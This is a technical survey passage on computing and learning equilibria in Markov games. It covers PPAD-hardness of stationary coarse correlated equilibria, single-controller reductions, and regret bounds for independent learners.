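Backward induction finds a CCE but can fail to find stricter kinds of equilibrium. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a Markov game, a mediator draws a complete policy for every player before the episode and shows each player only its own. No player can gain by deviating, even to a policy that depends on history. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, mention a traffic coordinator that sends cars their complete routing policies before they set off.

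They show the failure with a two-step game. Player 1 first either stops, for a payoff of 5/4, or enters a game of Bach or Stravinsky, where both players get 0 unless they choose the same composer. Matching on Bach gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, and matching on Stravinsky reverses these payoffs. Using a shared fair coin to pick one of the two matching outcomes is a correlated equilibrium of the second step, with an average payoff of 3/2 for player 1. Since 3/2 exceeds 5/4, player 1 enters under backward induction.

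But player 1 sees its whole policy before it decides whether to enter. Entering gives it a payoff of 2 if the policy is to play Bach, but only 1 if the policy is to play Stravinsky. In the second case player 1 does better to stop, which raises its average payoff from 3/2 to 13/8. A player who learns the second recommendation only after entering cannot do this.

The fix is to use, at every state, a correlated equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is the same whichever action the mediator recommends. The player then learns nothing from the recommendation about how good it will be to reach that state. The coin toss in Bach or Stravinsky does not qualify, though it would if both matching outcomes gave each player a payoff of 1. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, so every normal-form game has such an equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard, but finding an equilibrium of this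 broader kind is easy when the number of players is fixed. The algorithm tries every combination of the players' payoffs on a fine grid, and for each one uses a linear program to look for a correlated equilibrium that gives every player roughly the assumed payoff under every recommendation.

Backward induction with these equilibria works if the mediator draws the recommendations at different states independently. A player who has seen its own policy then still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the values computed for later states remain approximately right. With $n$ players, up to $A$ actions each, horizon $H$ and $S$ states, the algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in time

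$$S\left(\frac{AH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(n)},$$

times a polynomial in the number of bits in the game's description. It is the first algorithm for such equilibria in Markov games that is polynomial in both $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game, for a fixed number of players. For two players, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the grid has about 10,000 combinations at each state. For ten players it would have about $10^{20}$.

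If the recommendations at different states must be independent, the poor scaling is probably unavoidable. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is then PPAD-hard even with two steps, either for many players with an allowed error proportional to $1/n$ or for three players with an exponentially small allowed error. They leave open whether correlating the recommendations across states would help.

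The algorithm takes the game as input and runs as a single program. Its output is also a CCE, but again not a sparse one, because drawing recommendations independently at each state generally produces a mixture of exponentially many product policies.

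## Stationary equilibria in discounted games

Backward induction and V-learning both need a last step. Many models of long interactions have none and discount later rewards instead. In a discounted Markov game the rewards and transitions do not depend on the step, and player $i$'s value is

$$V_i(\sigma)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{h-1}R_i(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts the value on the same scale as a single reward.

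Stationary policies, which depend only on the state, are a natural choice because the game is the same at every step. For ten states and two players with two actions each, a stationary joint policy is a table of 40 numbers. A policy that varies with the step would need infinitely many, so Daskalakis and colleagues cut it off after about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps and let the players act arbitrarily after that. This changes values by at most order $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the policy covers 461 steps and takes 18,440 numbers, and the players must count the steps.

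Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, which is also a stationary CCE. Memory does not help a player who deviates from a stationary joint policy, because that player faces an MDP, which has a stationary optimal policy.

### Backward induction can go round in circles

Backward induction from the cut-off gives a policy that depends on the step, and this policy may not converge as the cut-off moves further away. Take a two-state game with $\gamma=1/2$ in which only one player moves at a time.

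- In state $v$ player 1 moves. Stopping ends the game and pays player 2 a reward of 1. Continuing pays nothing and leads to $w$.
- In state $w$ player 2 moves. Returning leads to $v$ and pays player 1 a reward of 1. Leaving ends the game, pays player 2 a reward of 1/5 and costs player 1 a reward of 1.

At the last step player 2 leaves, and player 1 is indifferent, so suppose that player 1 stops. One step earlier, player 2 prefers to return, because player 1 is about to stop, and a reward of 1 in the next step is worth 1/2 now. One step before that, player 1 continues, to collect the reward for player 2's return. The choices go on like this:

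| Steps before the last | Player 1 in $v$ | Player 2 in $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop | Leave |
| 1 | Stop | Return |
| 2 | Continue | Return |
| 3 | Continue | Leave |
| 4 | Stop | Leave |

The pattern repeats every four steps, however long the game is. At each step, the players' choices are best replies given the play that follows, so the pattern is a Nash equilibrium of the truncated game. However, it does not yield a stationary policy.

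In a zero-sum game the values always converge, because each step backwards shrinks the difference between any two sets of value estimates by the factor $\gamma$ (Shapley, 1953). The argument fails here because a tiny change in player 2's estimates can flip player 2's choice in $w$, which moves player 1's reward from $-1$ to 1. In a zero-sum game, player 1 is nearly indifferent whenever player 2 is, so such a flip would barely affect player 1.

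The stationary equilibrium requires both players to mix. Player 1 is willing to mix only if continuing is worth nothing, so player 2 must return with probability 1/2. Player 2 is willing to mix only if returning is worth 1/5, so being in $v$ must be worth 2/5 to player 2. If player 1 stops with probability $x$, this means

$$x+(1-x)\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15=\tfrac25,$$

and so $x=1/3$. If the payment for leaving were 2/7 instead of 1/5, player 1 would have to stop with probability 1/2. The payment for leaving therefore fixes a probability in a different state, and the hardness proof exploits this.

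### Turn-based games leave nothing to correlate

Allowing correlation makes equilibria easy to compute in normal-form games, but it does not help in the game above. A mediator could recommend a pair of actions in $v$, but player 2's action there affects neither the rewards nor the next state. So if the players draw their actions independently in each state, with the same marginal probabilities as under the mediator, nobody's value changes, whether they follow the mediator or opt out. The same is true of every turn-based game, where a single player's action determines the rewards and the next state at each state. Replacing the joint distributions with independent draws in this way therefore turns a stationary $\varepsilon$-CCE of a turn-based game into a stationary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

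Daskalakis and colleagues used this collapse to prove that, for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, computing a stationary $\varepsilon$-CCE is PPAD-hard, even in two-player turn-based games with $\gamma=1/2$. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, whichever state play starts in. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved a similar result for stationary Nash equilibria, but *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) points out that their proof needs a number of players that grows with the size of the game. The 2025 paper also gives a simpler proof of hardness for Nash equilibria.

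Every normal-form game is a one-state game, so computing stationary Nash equilibria is at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in normal-form games, which is PPAD-hard. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that this argument does not explain the hardness of turn-based games at constant accuracy. It also does not explain the hardness of stationary CCEs, since CCEs are easy to compute in one-state games.

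The proof starts from a generalized circuit, a network of gates whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1. The wires may run in loops, so one cannot simply compute their values in order. Rubinstein proved that finding numbers that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete at some constant accuracy. Daskalakis and colleagues give each wire a state, and the number on the wire is the probability that the state's player chooses action 1. Each gate that adds or compares numbers also gets a helper state, which plays the role of $w$. Leaving the helper state of an adding gate leads to the states of the gate's inputs, where the reward depends on the probabilities there instead of being fixed. The input probabilities therefore determine the output probability.

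One player controls all the wire states and another controls all the helper states. Different gates may then require different rewards for the second player in the same wire state. Daskalakis and colleagues remove these conflicts by first rewriting the circuit, so that two players are enough.

### One player controls every transition

Because of this collapse, the theorem's hard games allow no useful correlation, which leaves doubt about what the theorem shows about CCEs. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (July 2026) answered this doubt in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, using games in which both players affect the rewards but one player, the controller, decides every transition. In these games, computing a stationary $\varepsilon$-CCE is still PPAD-hard with two players, two actions each and any fixed discount factor in $[1/16, 1)$.

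In these games, a correlated joint policy can be an exact CCE even when its independent version is not a Nash equilibrium. This happens in an example by Farina and colleagues. In one state, the mediator recommends the action pair (0,0) with probability 4/5 and (1,1) with probability 1/5, and the second player earns 1 for matching the controller. If both players follow the mediator, the second player always matches. If they drew their actions independently with the same frequencies, they would match with probability only 17/25, and the second player could do better by always playing 0, which matches with probability 4/5.

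The reduction uses Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem in which each node of a circuit, possibly with loops, takes the value 0, 1 or "undefined". Each node has a state in the game where both players choose 0 or 1. The second player gets a reward of 1 for matching the controller, and the controller gets a reward of 1 whenever the second player chooses 1. The node's value is 1 if the second player chooses 1 with probability at least 3/4, 0 if this probability is at most 1/4, and undefined otherwise. The discount factor is $\gamma=1/16$, so future rewards matter little.

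1. *Copying.* Suppose that the controller chooses 1 with probability at least 15/16 but the second player does so with probability at most 3/4. Then always choosing 1 would raise the second player's chance of matching by at least 1/8. This is worth $\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac{15}{128}$ at once and can cost at most $\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac8{128}$ later, so the second player would gain at least 7/128 by opting out. In an accurate enough CCE the second player therefore copies a nearly certain controller, however correlated their actions are.
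2. *Forcing.* The controller's own action does not change its immediate reward, so it cares only about where play goes next. If one action leads to a future worth at least 1/256 more than the other, the controller must choose it with probability at least 15/16, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below 1/65,536.

In a NOT gate, the controller's action 0 at the output leads to the input's state, and action 1 leads to a state that gives the controller a reward of 1/2 forever. If the input is 0, the input's state is worth at most 19/64 to the controller, so the controller chooses 1, the second player copies, and the output is 1. If the input is 1, the input's state is worth at least 45/64, so the controller chooses 0 and the output is 0. An OR gate works in a similar way.

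With only these gates, marking every node undefined would always be a solution. Pure-Circuit therefore has a third gate, PURIFY, with one input and two outputs, at least one of which must be 0 or 1 even if the input is undefined. Farina and colleagues compare the input's worth with 89/128 at one output and with 39/128 at the other. The first comparison can be unclear only if the second player's probability at the input is between 2/3 and 3/4, and the other comparison only if it is between 1/4 and 1/3. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one comparison is always clear.

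A small discount factor is not a real restriction, because a game with $\gamma=1/16$ can be converted into one with $\gamma=1/2$ that has exactly the same values and incentives. In the new game, play stays in its current state with probability 14/15 at each step and otherwise moves as before.

Hard single-controller games cannot have the collapse, because the learning method optimistic policy gradient converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in those that do, according to Farina and colleagues. They also note that the problem is easy if the controller doesn't affect the rewards. The other players can then play a CCE in each state separately, and the controller solves an MDP.

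### Equilibrium from every state, or only on average

Both theorems concern perfect equilibria, in which no player can gain much by deviating, whatever the starting state. A weaker definition limits only the expected gain from a given starting distribution, so it can allow mistakes in states that are rarely or never reached. For example, if the game with states $v$ and $w$ always starts in $v$, player 1 can stop there with probability 1 instead of 1/3, because player 2 would leave in $w$. Neither player gains by deviating.

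Starting in a random state helps, but with $S$ states, a mistake at one state adds only about $1/S$ of the mistake's size to the average. A small fraction of the gates can therefore fail at constant accuracy. The table gives the accuracy at which each problem is PPAD-hard.

| Requirement | Turn-based games (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Single controller (Farina and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| From every state | Constant | Constant, below 1/65,536 |
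| On average | Order $1/S$ | Order $1/S^2$ |
| On average, given PCP for PPAD | Constant | Constant |

In the single-controller proof, the second player may also gain by opting out in states where copying fails but lose in states where the mediator's correlation serves it well, and these gains and losses can cancel on average. Farina and colleagues therefore give the controller a small bonus for not matching. If the losses from giving up correlation offset the second player's gains, the controller can now gain by opting out and drawing its actions independently. Without a further assumption, the proof needs a bonus of order $1/S$, which is why the accuracy drops to order $1/S^2$.

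The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture says that satisfying the gates remains PPAD-hard even when a small constant fraction of them may fail. The two teams used different versions, one for generalized circuits and one for Pure-Circuit, which *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows to be equivalent. OpenAI announced a proof of a stronger version in September 2026, as Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) mention in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, a paper on matching markets. With that proof, the last row of the table would no longer depend on the conjecture, though Panageas, Shein and colleagues still state their own constant-accuracy result as conditional on it. The constants are still tiny or unspecified, so an efficient algorithm might still find stationary CCEs with an error such as 0.01.

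### Stationary is not the same restriction as sparse

Foster and colleagues' theorems also concern CCEs restricted to a special form, but a different one. Their CCE must be a mixture of a small number of product policies, each of which may vary with the step. A stationary CCE must repeat the same rule at every step, but the rule may be correlated, and fixing its random draws in advance would usually produce a mixture of exponentially many product policies.

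Neither theorem implies the other, because a game can be hard for one problem and easy for the other. In a turn-based game, a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard to find, but a sparse CCE can be found by working backwards from a cut-off. Only one player moves at each step, so picking that player's best action gives a single product policy that is nearly a Nash equilibrium, and therefore a sparse CCE of length one. In Foster and colleagues' three-player game with the kibitzer, a stationary CCE is easy to find because the game has one state. Linear programming finds a CCE of the stage game, and the players use shared random bits to draw from it at every step. A sparse CCE is hard to find in this game because it must be a mixture of a short list of product policies.

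Farina and colleagues point out that no-regret learning over stationary policies is efficient in single-controller games. The controller's value is linear in the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state, and the other players cannot change these frequencies, so every player can run a standard no-regret algorithm. If a mediator then draws one of the resulting policy profiles before the game starts, no player gains much by ignoring the draw and playing a fixed stationary policy. This is still not a stationary CCE in the sense of the hardness theorem, because the single draw correlates the players' actions across states and across visits to the same state.

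Farina and colleagues leave open whether general discounted games also have an efficient algorithm with which players use stationary policies and have low regret compared with the best stationary policy. Foster and colleagues' theorems do not rule this out, because their comparison policies may use memory. The hardness of stationary CCEs does not either, because the average of the learners' play is a mixture in which one joint policy is drawn at the start, and such a mixture is generally not stationary. Unless PPAD = P, the hardness result does rule out learners that quickly settle on fixed policies. If both players in a turn-based game soon stopped changing their stationary policies and had low regret from then on, they would have computed a stationary Nash equilibrium.

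## Settings where independent learners do reach low regret

The hardness proofs by Foster and colleagues require a stage game whose Nash equilibria are hard to compute, comparison policies with memory, an episode long enough for a player to learn to predict the others, and a learner that runs in polynomial time. Independent learners can reach low regret when one of these is missing.

### Two-player zero-sum games

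The reduction turns a sparse CCE of a repeated game into an approximate Nash equilibrium of the stage game. When the stage game is two-player and zero-sum, linear programming finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time, so the reduction does not show that finding a sparse CCE is hard.

Players who know a two-player zero-sum Markov game do not need to learn. Each player can work backwards from the last step, solve the zero-sum game at every state, and obtain a Markov policy that secures the value of the game against any opponent. When both play such policies, neither can gain by deviating, even if they computed different equilibria. In the general-sum game Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, two players who independently pick an equilibrium may choose different composers and both get nothing.

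In an unknown two-player zero-sum game, V-learning works without shared random bits. Let $\sigma$ be an $\varepsilon$-CCE with expected reward $V(\sigma)$ for player 1, and let the two players draw independently from their own parts of it, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Player 1 gains at most $\varepsilon$ by opting out of $\sigma$, so no policy earns more than $V(\sigma)+\varepsilon$ against $\sigma_2$. Player 2 also gains at most $\varepsilon$ by opting out, so $\sigma_1$ earns at least $V(\sigma)-\varepsilon$ against every policy, including $\sigma_2$. Player 1 can therefore gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the independent pair, and the same holds for player 2.

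The two players can therefore learn for $T^{2/3}$ episodes and then play the output policy, each making its random draws privately instead of using shared random bits. Both have regret of order $T^{2/3}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game, even against policies with memory.

Other algorithms keep learning throughout. In 2021 Wei, Lee, Zhang and Luo analyzed one for discounted zero-sum games. Each player runs an optimistic gradient method at every state while slowly updating its estimates of the states' values. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022), by Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, gives the algorithm's regret as order $\sqrt T$, or $T^{7/8}$ when the players learn from samples and can always reach every state. Yorulmaz and colleagues note that later algorithms need less coordination between the players.

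These guarantees hold only for two players. In the kibitzer game, the three players' payoffs also sum to zero, apart from the tiny amounts that encode their actions, but low regret for all three is still hard to achieve.

### Comparing only with Markov policies

If regret is measured only against the best fixed Markov policy, the four-policy mixture in ten-step matching pennies has zero regret, although a player with memory could win 95% of the time. The reduction no longer works under this definition, but that does not make learning easy, because the opponents can still change how often a comparison policy reaches each state.

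A single change of this kind can cause high regret for a learner that runs a copy of Hedge at every state. In an example adapted from Erez and colleagues, the opponents keep play away from a state $w$ for the first third of $T$ episodes and send it there in every later episode. After each episode, the learner sees the costs of both actions in $w$, even when play does not reach $w$. Action 1 has cost 1 and action 2 has cost 0 in the first third, and the costs are reversed after that.

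A player who always chooses action 1 in $w$ incurs no loss there. But by the time play starts to reach $w$, action 2 has a lead of $T/3$ in Hedge's totals, and action 1 needs another $T/3$ episodes to catch up. Until then the learner chooses action 2 at least half the time, so its regret is at least $T/6$.

Limiting how far one action can get ahead solves this problem. In mirror descent, a player chooses each new strategy by balancing the latest costs against the distance from its previous strategy. Hedge is one form of mirror descent, but its distance, the KL divergence, can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that the distance never exceeds $D$. Let $q_t$ be the weight of a state in episode $t$, $\ell_t$ the vector of action costs there, and $r_t$ the learner's extra cost compared with a fixed strategy. For the optimistic version of mirror descent,

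$$\sum_t q_t r_t\le\frac D\eta\Big(q_1+\sum_t|q_{t+1}-q_t|\Big)+c\,\eta\sum_t q_t\,\|\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}\|_\infty^2$$

for a constant $c$. The learner does not need to know the weights. What matters is their total change, which is small if the opponents change their policies slowly.

Erez and colleagues used this bound in 2022 to argue that every player can have regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Their theorem has the following assumptions:

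- All players run the same algorithm, use Markov policies, and may affect the transitions.
- After each episode, each player sees the exact expected cost of each of its actions in every state, given everyone's current policies.
- The comparison policies are Markov. They may be built from the player's own policies by replacing each action in each state with another, which makes the guarantee stronger than one for a single fixed Markov policy.

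Players who see only their own paths through the game can achieve regret of order at most $T^{8/9}$ if every state has at least some fixed positive probability of being reached, whatever Markov policies the players use.

Later papers disagree about what the theorem covers. Foster and colleagues describe it as a general result for Markov deviations, as do Cai, Luo and colleagues in *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024). Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a 2025 version and say the guarantee holds only if players cannot affect one another's transitions. They also list as open whether efficient independent learning is possible in general when players are restricted to Markov policies, a question the 2022 theorem would largely have answered.

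The narrower description is probably right, because the 2022 proof has a gap. The algorithm plays every action with probability at least some $\gamma>0$, which keeps the distance $D$ finite. To show that the players change their policies slowly, Erez and colleagues bound the regret at each state by a term of order $\log T$, plus a term for changes in the costs, minus a multiple of the squared changes in the player's strategy. This kind of regret is never negative, so they conclude that the squared changes sum to order $\log T$.

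But a player with one clearly better action still plays the worse one with probability at least $\gamma$, so its regret at that state is at least of order $\gamma T$. With the paper's choice of $\gamma$, this is of order $T^{3/4}$, far more than $\log T$. Adding the missing $\gamma T$ term weakens the bound on policy changes so much that the final regret bound exceeds $T$.

The gap does no harm in the special case where each player has its own state, which only its own actions change, while its costs depend on everyone's states and actions. A comparison policy's state weights are then the same in every episode, so the players can make $\gamma$ as small as $1/T$. The paper's regret bound for this case is of order $\log T$.

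Low regret against Markov policies would be enough if players could not remember earlier steps, or if the game's states already recorded everything useful. It would also be enough if the opponents' policies converged, because the best reply to one fixed Markov policy is Markov. But if all players' policies converged with low regret, they would be close to a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute in general.

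Foster and colleagues call guarantees of low regret against Markov policies interesting but possibly too weak, because practitioners commonly use policies with memory, which often earn more. In their two-step example, memory raises a player's average reward from 1/2 to 3/4. Their theorem for Markov policies implies that, unless PPAD = P, for every efficient learner with such a guarantee there is a game where some player could earn much more by using memory, however low that player's regret against Markov policies.

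### Learners who see their opponents' policies

Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm, Optimistic Policy EXP3, requires the opponents to reveal their policies after each episode. The learner uses these policies and its estimate of the game to compute an optimistic value for every policy in its comparison class. It then updates a probability for each one, much as Hedge does for actions. DORIS, published by Zhan, Lee and Yang in 2022, also keeps a probability distribution over policies. It extends the approach to games with too many states to list, and if every player uses it, the mixture of their policies approaches a CCE.

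Both algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt T$ against arbitrary opponents, for a suitable comparison class, and the regret depends on the number of comparison policies only through its logarithm. Because the learner sees the opponent's policies, it has the information without which learning is impossible against opponents like Tian and colleagues' combination lock.

In general, the running time of these algorithms grows with the number of policies, and there are exponentially many. The algorithms are therefore consistent with the theorem, because they do not run in polynomial time. Seeing the opponents' policies doesn't remove the computational difficulty, because Foster and colleagues' hardness results hold even for a central program that knows every player's policy. The algorithms are practical if the learner only needs to compete with a short list, such as 1,000 policies prepared in advance.

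### Short episodes

The hardness proof yields a useful approximate equilibrium only if $\ln T$ is small compared with $\varepsilon^2H$, so it rules out little when episodes are short. Yorulmaz and colleagues published an independent-learning algorithm for short episodes in September 2026. Their algorithm allows all players to affect the transitions, and its regret bound covers comparison policies with memory.

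Each player runs optimistic mirror descent at every state and step, with costs between 0 and 1 per step. The algorithm measures the distance between strategies using a smoothed entropy, which adds $1/A$ to every probability inside the logarithms, where $A$ is the player's number of actions. This keeps any two strategies within a distance of $2\ln(A+1)$. For example, a player with two actions and a learning rate of 0.01 may have moved entirely to one action. If the other action then costs 1 less in each episode, the player can move entirely to it after about 220 episodes, however long the first action had been better.

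The learning rate depends on the step:

$$\eta_h=\eta_0\,T^{-\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}}.$$

Players therefore learn slowly at the beginning of the episode and quickly at the end. We can see why by fixing a comparison policy, possibly with memory, and following the histories it may reach.

1. The probability of reaching a history at step $h$ depends only on the opponents' policies at earlier steps. A player's strategy at step $j$ changes by at most $6H\eta_j$ per episode. Over $T$ episodes, the probabilities of all histories at step $h$ therefore change by at most $6mHT\sum_{j<h}\eta_j$ in total, for $m$ players. The number of histories does not matter.
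2. The weighted regret bound divides this change by $\eta_h$, which gives a term of order $T\eta_{h-1}/\eta_h$. This is small only if the players learn much more slowly at each step than at the next one.
3. Expected future costs change too, because the players adjust their strategies at later steps. The fastest changes happen at the last step, and they add a term of order $T\eta_H^3$.
4. A small learning rate also delays learning, and the first step adds a term of order $1/\eta_1$.

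The learning rates above make all these terms equal in order. Each player's average regret is at most $C\,T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, with

$$C=\frac{2H\ln(A+1)}{\eta_0}+12mH^3\ln(A+1)+\eta_0H^3+144\,\eta_0^3m^2H^7.$$

At $H=1$ the total regret is of order $T^{1/4}$, the rate that Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire proved for normal-form games. With $H$ steps, reaching average regret $\varepsilon$ takes $(C/\varepsilon)^{H+1/3}$ episodes, so each additional step multiplies the number of episodes by $C/\varepsilon$.

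If $C/\varepsilon$ were 10, the players would need 22 episodes at $H=1$, about 215,000 at $H=5$ and about $2\times10^{10}$ at $H=10$. Their learning rate at each step would be a tenth of the rate at the next step. At $H=5$, it would be $0.46\,\eta_0$ at the last step and $0.00005\,\eta_0$ at the first.

The true constant is much larger. For two players with two actions each and five steps, the best choice of $\eta_0$ gives $C\approx4{,}165$. With this constant, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.5, a tenth of the largest possible cost, only after about $8\times10^{20}$ episodes.

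A fixed short horizon also makes an older approach practical. Suppose this game has ten states and one starting state, and each player sees the other's policy after every episode. A player can face only 168,421 different sequences of states and opponent's actions when choosing an action, so it can run Hedge over all history-dependent policies by computing sums over the game tree. Hedge is guaranteed to reach the same accuracy after about 5.8 million episodes, against any opponent.

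The layered algorithm's guarantee does not depend on the number of states, but it requires fewer episodes than Hedge's guarantee only when there are more than about 35,000 states. Its larger advantage is in memory. With 1,000 states, the tree would have about $10^{13}$ decision points, while the layered algorithm stores a few numbers per state, step and action.

Under ETH for PPAD, some exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable if the players use Markov policies. For small constant $\varepsilon$, the reduction covers lists of up to $e^{\varepsilon^2H/16}$ policies, so no algorithm can always find an $\varepsilon$-CCE in time $e^{\varepsilon^2H/16}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game. A better algorithm could still replace the base $C/\varepsilon$ with a much smaller one.

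### What the players must observe

The bound above assumes full feedback, as does the $T^{3/4}$ bound of Erez and colleagues. Yorulmaz and colleagues also give a version for players who see only the states they visit and their own actions and costs. The players fix their policies for a block of episodes, estimate the expected costs from what they observe, and then update their policies. Each player plays every action with probability at least $\zeta/A$, where $\zeta=\varepsilon/(8H^2)$.

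This version requires reachability. Whenever all players explore in this way, play must reach every state at every step with probability at least some $\kappa$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes grows by a further factor of

$$\frac{A H^6}{\kappa\varepsilon^3}.$$

The condition excludes games like the earlier one with dead ends, which V-learning can handle.

However, reachability does not exclude the hard games. In Foster and colleagues' two-player repeated game, play is always in the blank state at odd steps, and exploring players reach each record state with probability at least $(\zeta/A)^2$ at even steps. Here $\kappa$ is only polynomially small, and the exponential factor comes from the number of steps.

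In simulations of four small games, the gap to a CCE fell both over 1,000 episodes with full feedback and over 500,000 episodes without it. These games have only two or three steps, so the simulations do not test how the algorithm scales with the horizon.

### Discounted games

Discounting shortens the effective horizon. Yorulmaz and colleagues cut a discounted game off after $L$ steps, run the layered algorithm on the shortened game, and let the players act uniformly at random afterwards. If $\varepsilon'$ is the average regret in the shortened game, the average regret in the full game is at most

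$$\varepsilon'+\frac{\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}.$$

The second term is the largest possible cost after step $L$. It appears only once because costs are never negative, so ignoring the later steps cannot increase the comparison policy's computed cost.

Both terms are at most $\varepsilon/2$ if the learning phase is long enough and $L \ge \frac{\ln(2/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon))}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$. For $\gamma=1/2$, $L$ must be at least 6 steps at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 9 at 0.01 and 12 at 0.001. The required number of episodes is $(2C/\varepsilon)^{L+1/3}$, where $C$ depends on $L$.

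If $2C=1$, the number of episodes is about 2 million at $\varepsilon=0.1$, $5\times10^{18}$ at 0.01 and $10^{37}$ at 0.001. Under a polynomial bound, every tenfold gain in accuracy would multiply the number of episodes by the same factor, but here the factor rises from about $2\times10^{12}$ to $2\times10^{18}$. This growth is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent increases with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

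If both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ are fixed, however, $L$ is also fixed, so the number of episodes is polynomial in the number of players and in $\ln A$, and does not depend on the number of states. With full feedback, independent learners can therefore reach any constant accuracy in polynomial time. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard to find at some constant accuracy, but that result does not apply here because these learners' policies vary with the step.

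This helps little when players are patient. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cut-off is 757 steps, and the number of episodes has more than 757 digits even if $2C/\varepsilon$ is only 10.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved a lower bound, assuming ETH for PPAD. For every rational discount factor $\gamma$ and number $k$, there is a number $K$ such that no polynomial-time algorithm can take every two-player discounted game of size $N$ and find a list of $N^k$ product Markov policies that form an $N^{-K}$-CCE. The bound applies to centralized algorithms as well as independent learners.

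The proof starts from the two-player repeated game in which players alternate between a blank state and record states. To fit this game into a discounted one, the proof multiplies the costs at step $h$ by $\gamma^{H-h}$. Discounting then multiplies them by $\gamma^{h-1}$, so every step has the same weight, $\gamma^{H-1}$. After step $H$, play moves to a state with zero cost.

An equilibrium of the discounted game is useful only if its error is small compared with the discount weight $\gamma^{H-1}$. If the horizon $H$ were proportional to the number of actions $n$, this weight would be exponentially small in $n$. The construction therefore repeats the stage game only on the order of $\log n$ times, which keeps the weight inverse-polynomial in $n$. For example, it is $2/n^{10}$ when $\gamma=1/2$ and $H=10\log_2 n$.

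The short horizon is also why the proof needs ETH for PPAD instead of PPAD ≠ P. The forecasting argument has an error of order $\sqrt{\ln T/H}$, which is constant when $T$ is polynomial in $n$ and $H$ is of order $\log n$, so the reduction finds Nash equilibria only to constant accuracy. PPAD ≠ P is not known to make that problem hard, and Rubinstein's theorem needs the stronger hypothesis. The proof's version of the hypothesis does not allow the logarithmic savings that the usual version does, but Rubinstein's theorem does not need this stricter form.

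The upper and lower bounds nearly match, since a quasi-polynomial algorithm exists and a polynomial one probably does not. But the lower bound applies only when the required accuracy is a sufficiently high power of $1/N$, and it does not rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial yet much faster than the layered one. Yorulmaz and colleagues leave the exact complexity open and ask whether players could learn efficiently with a coordination device weaker than shared random bits.
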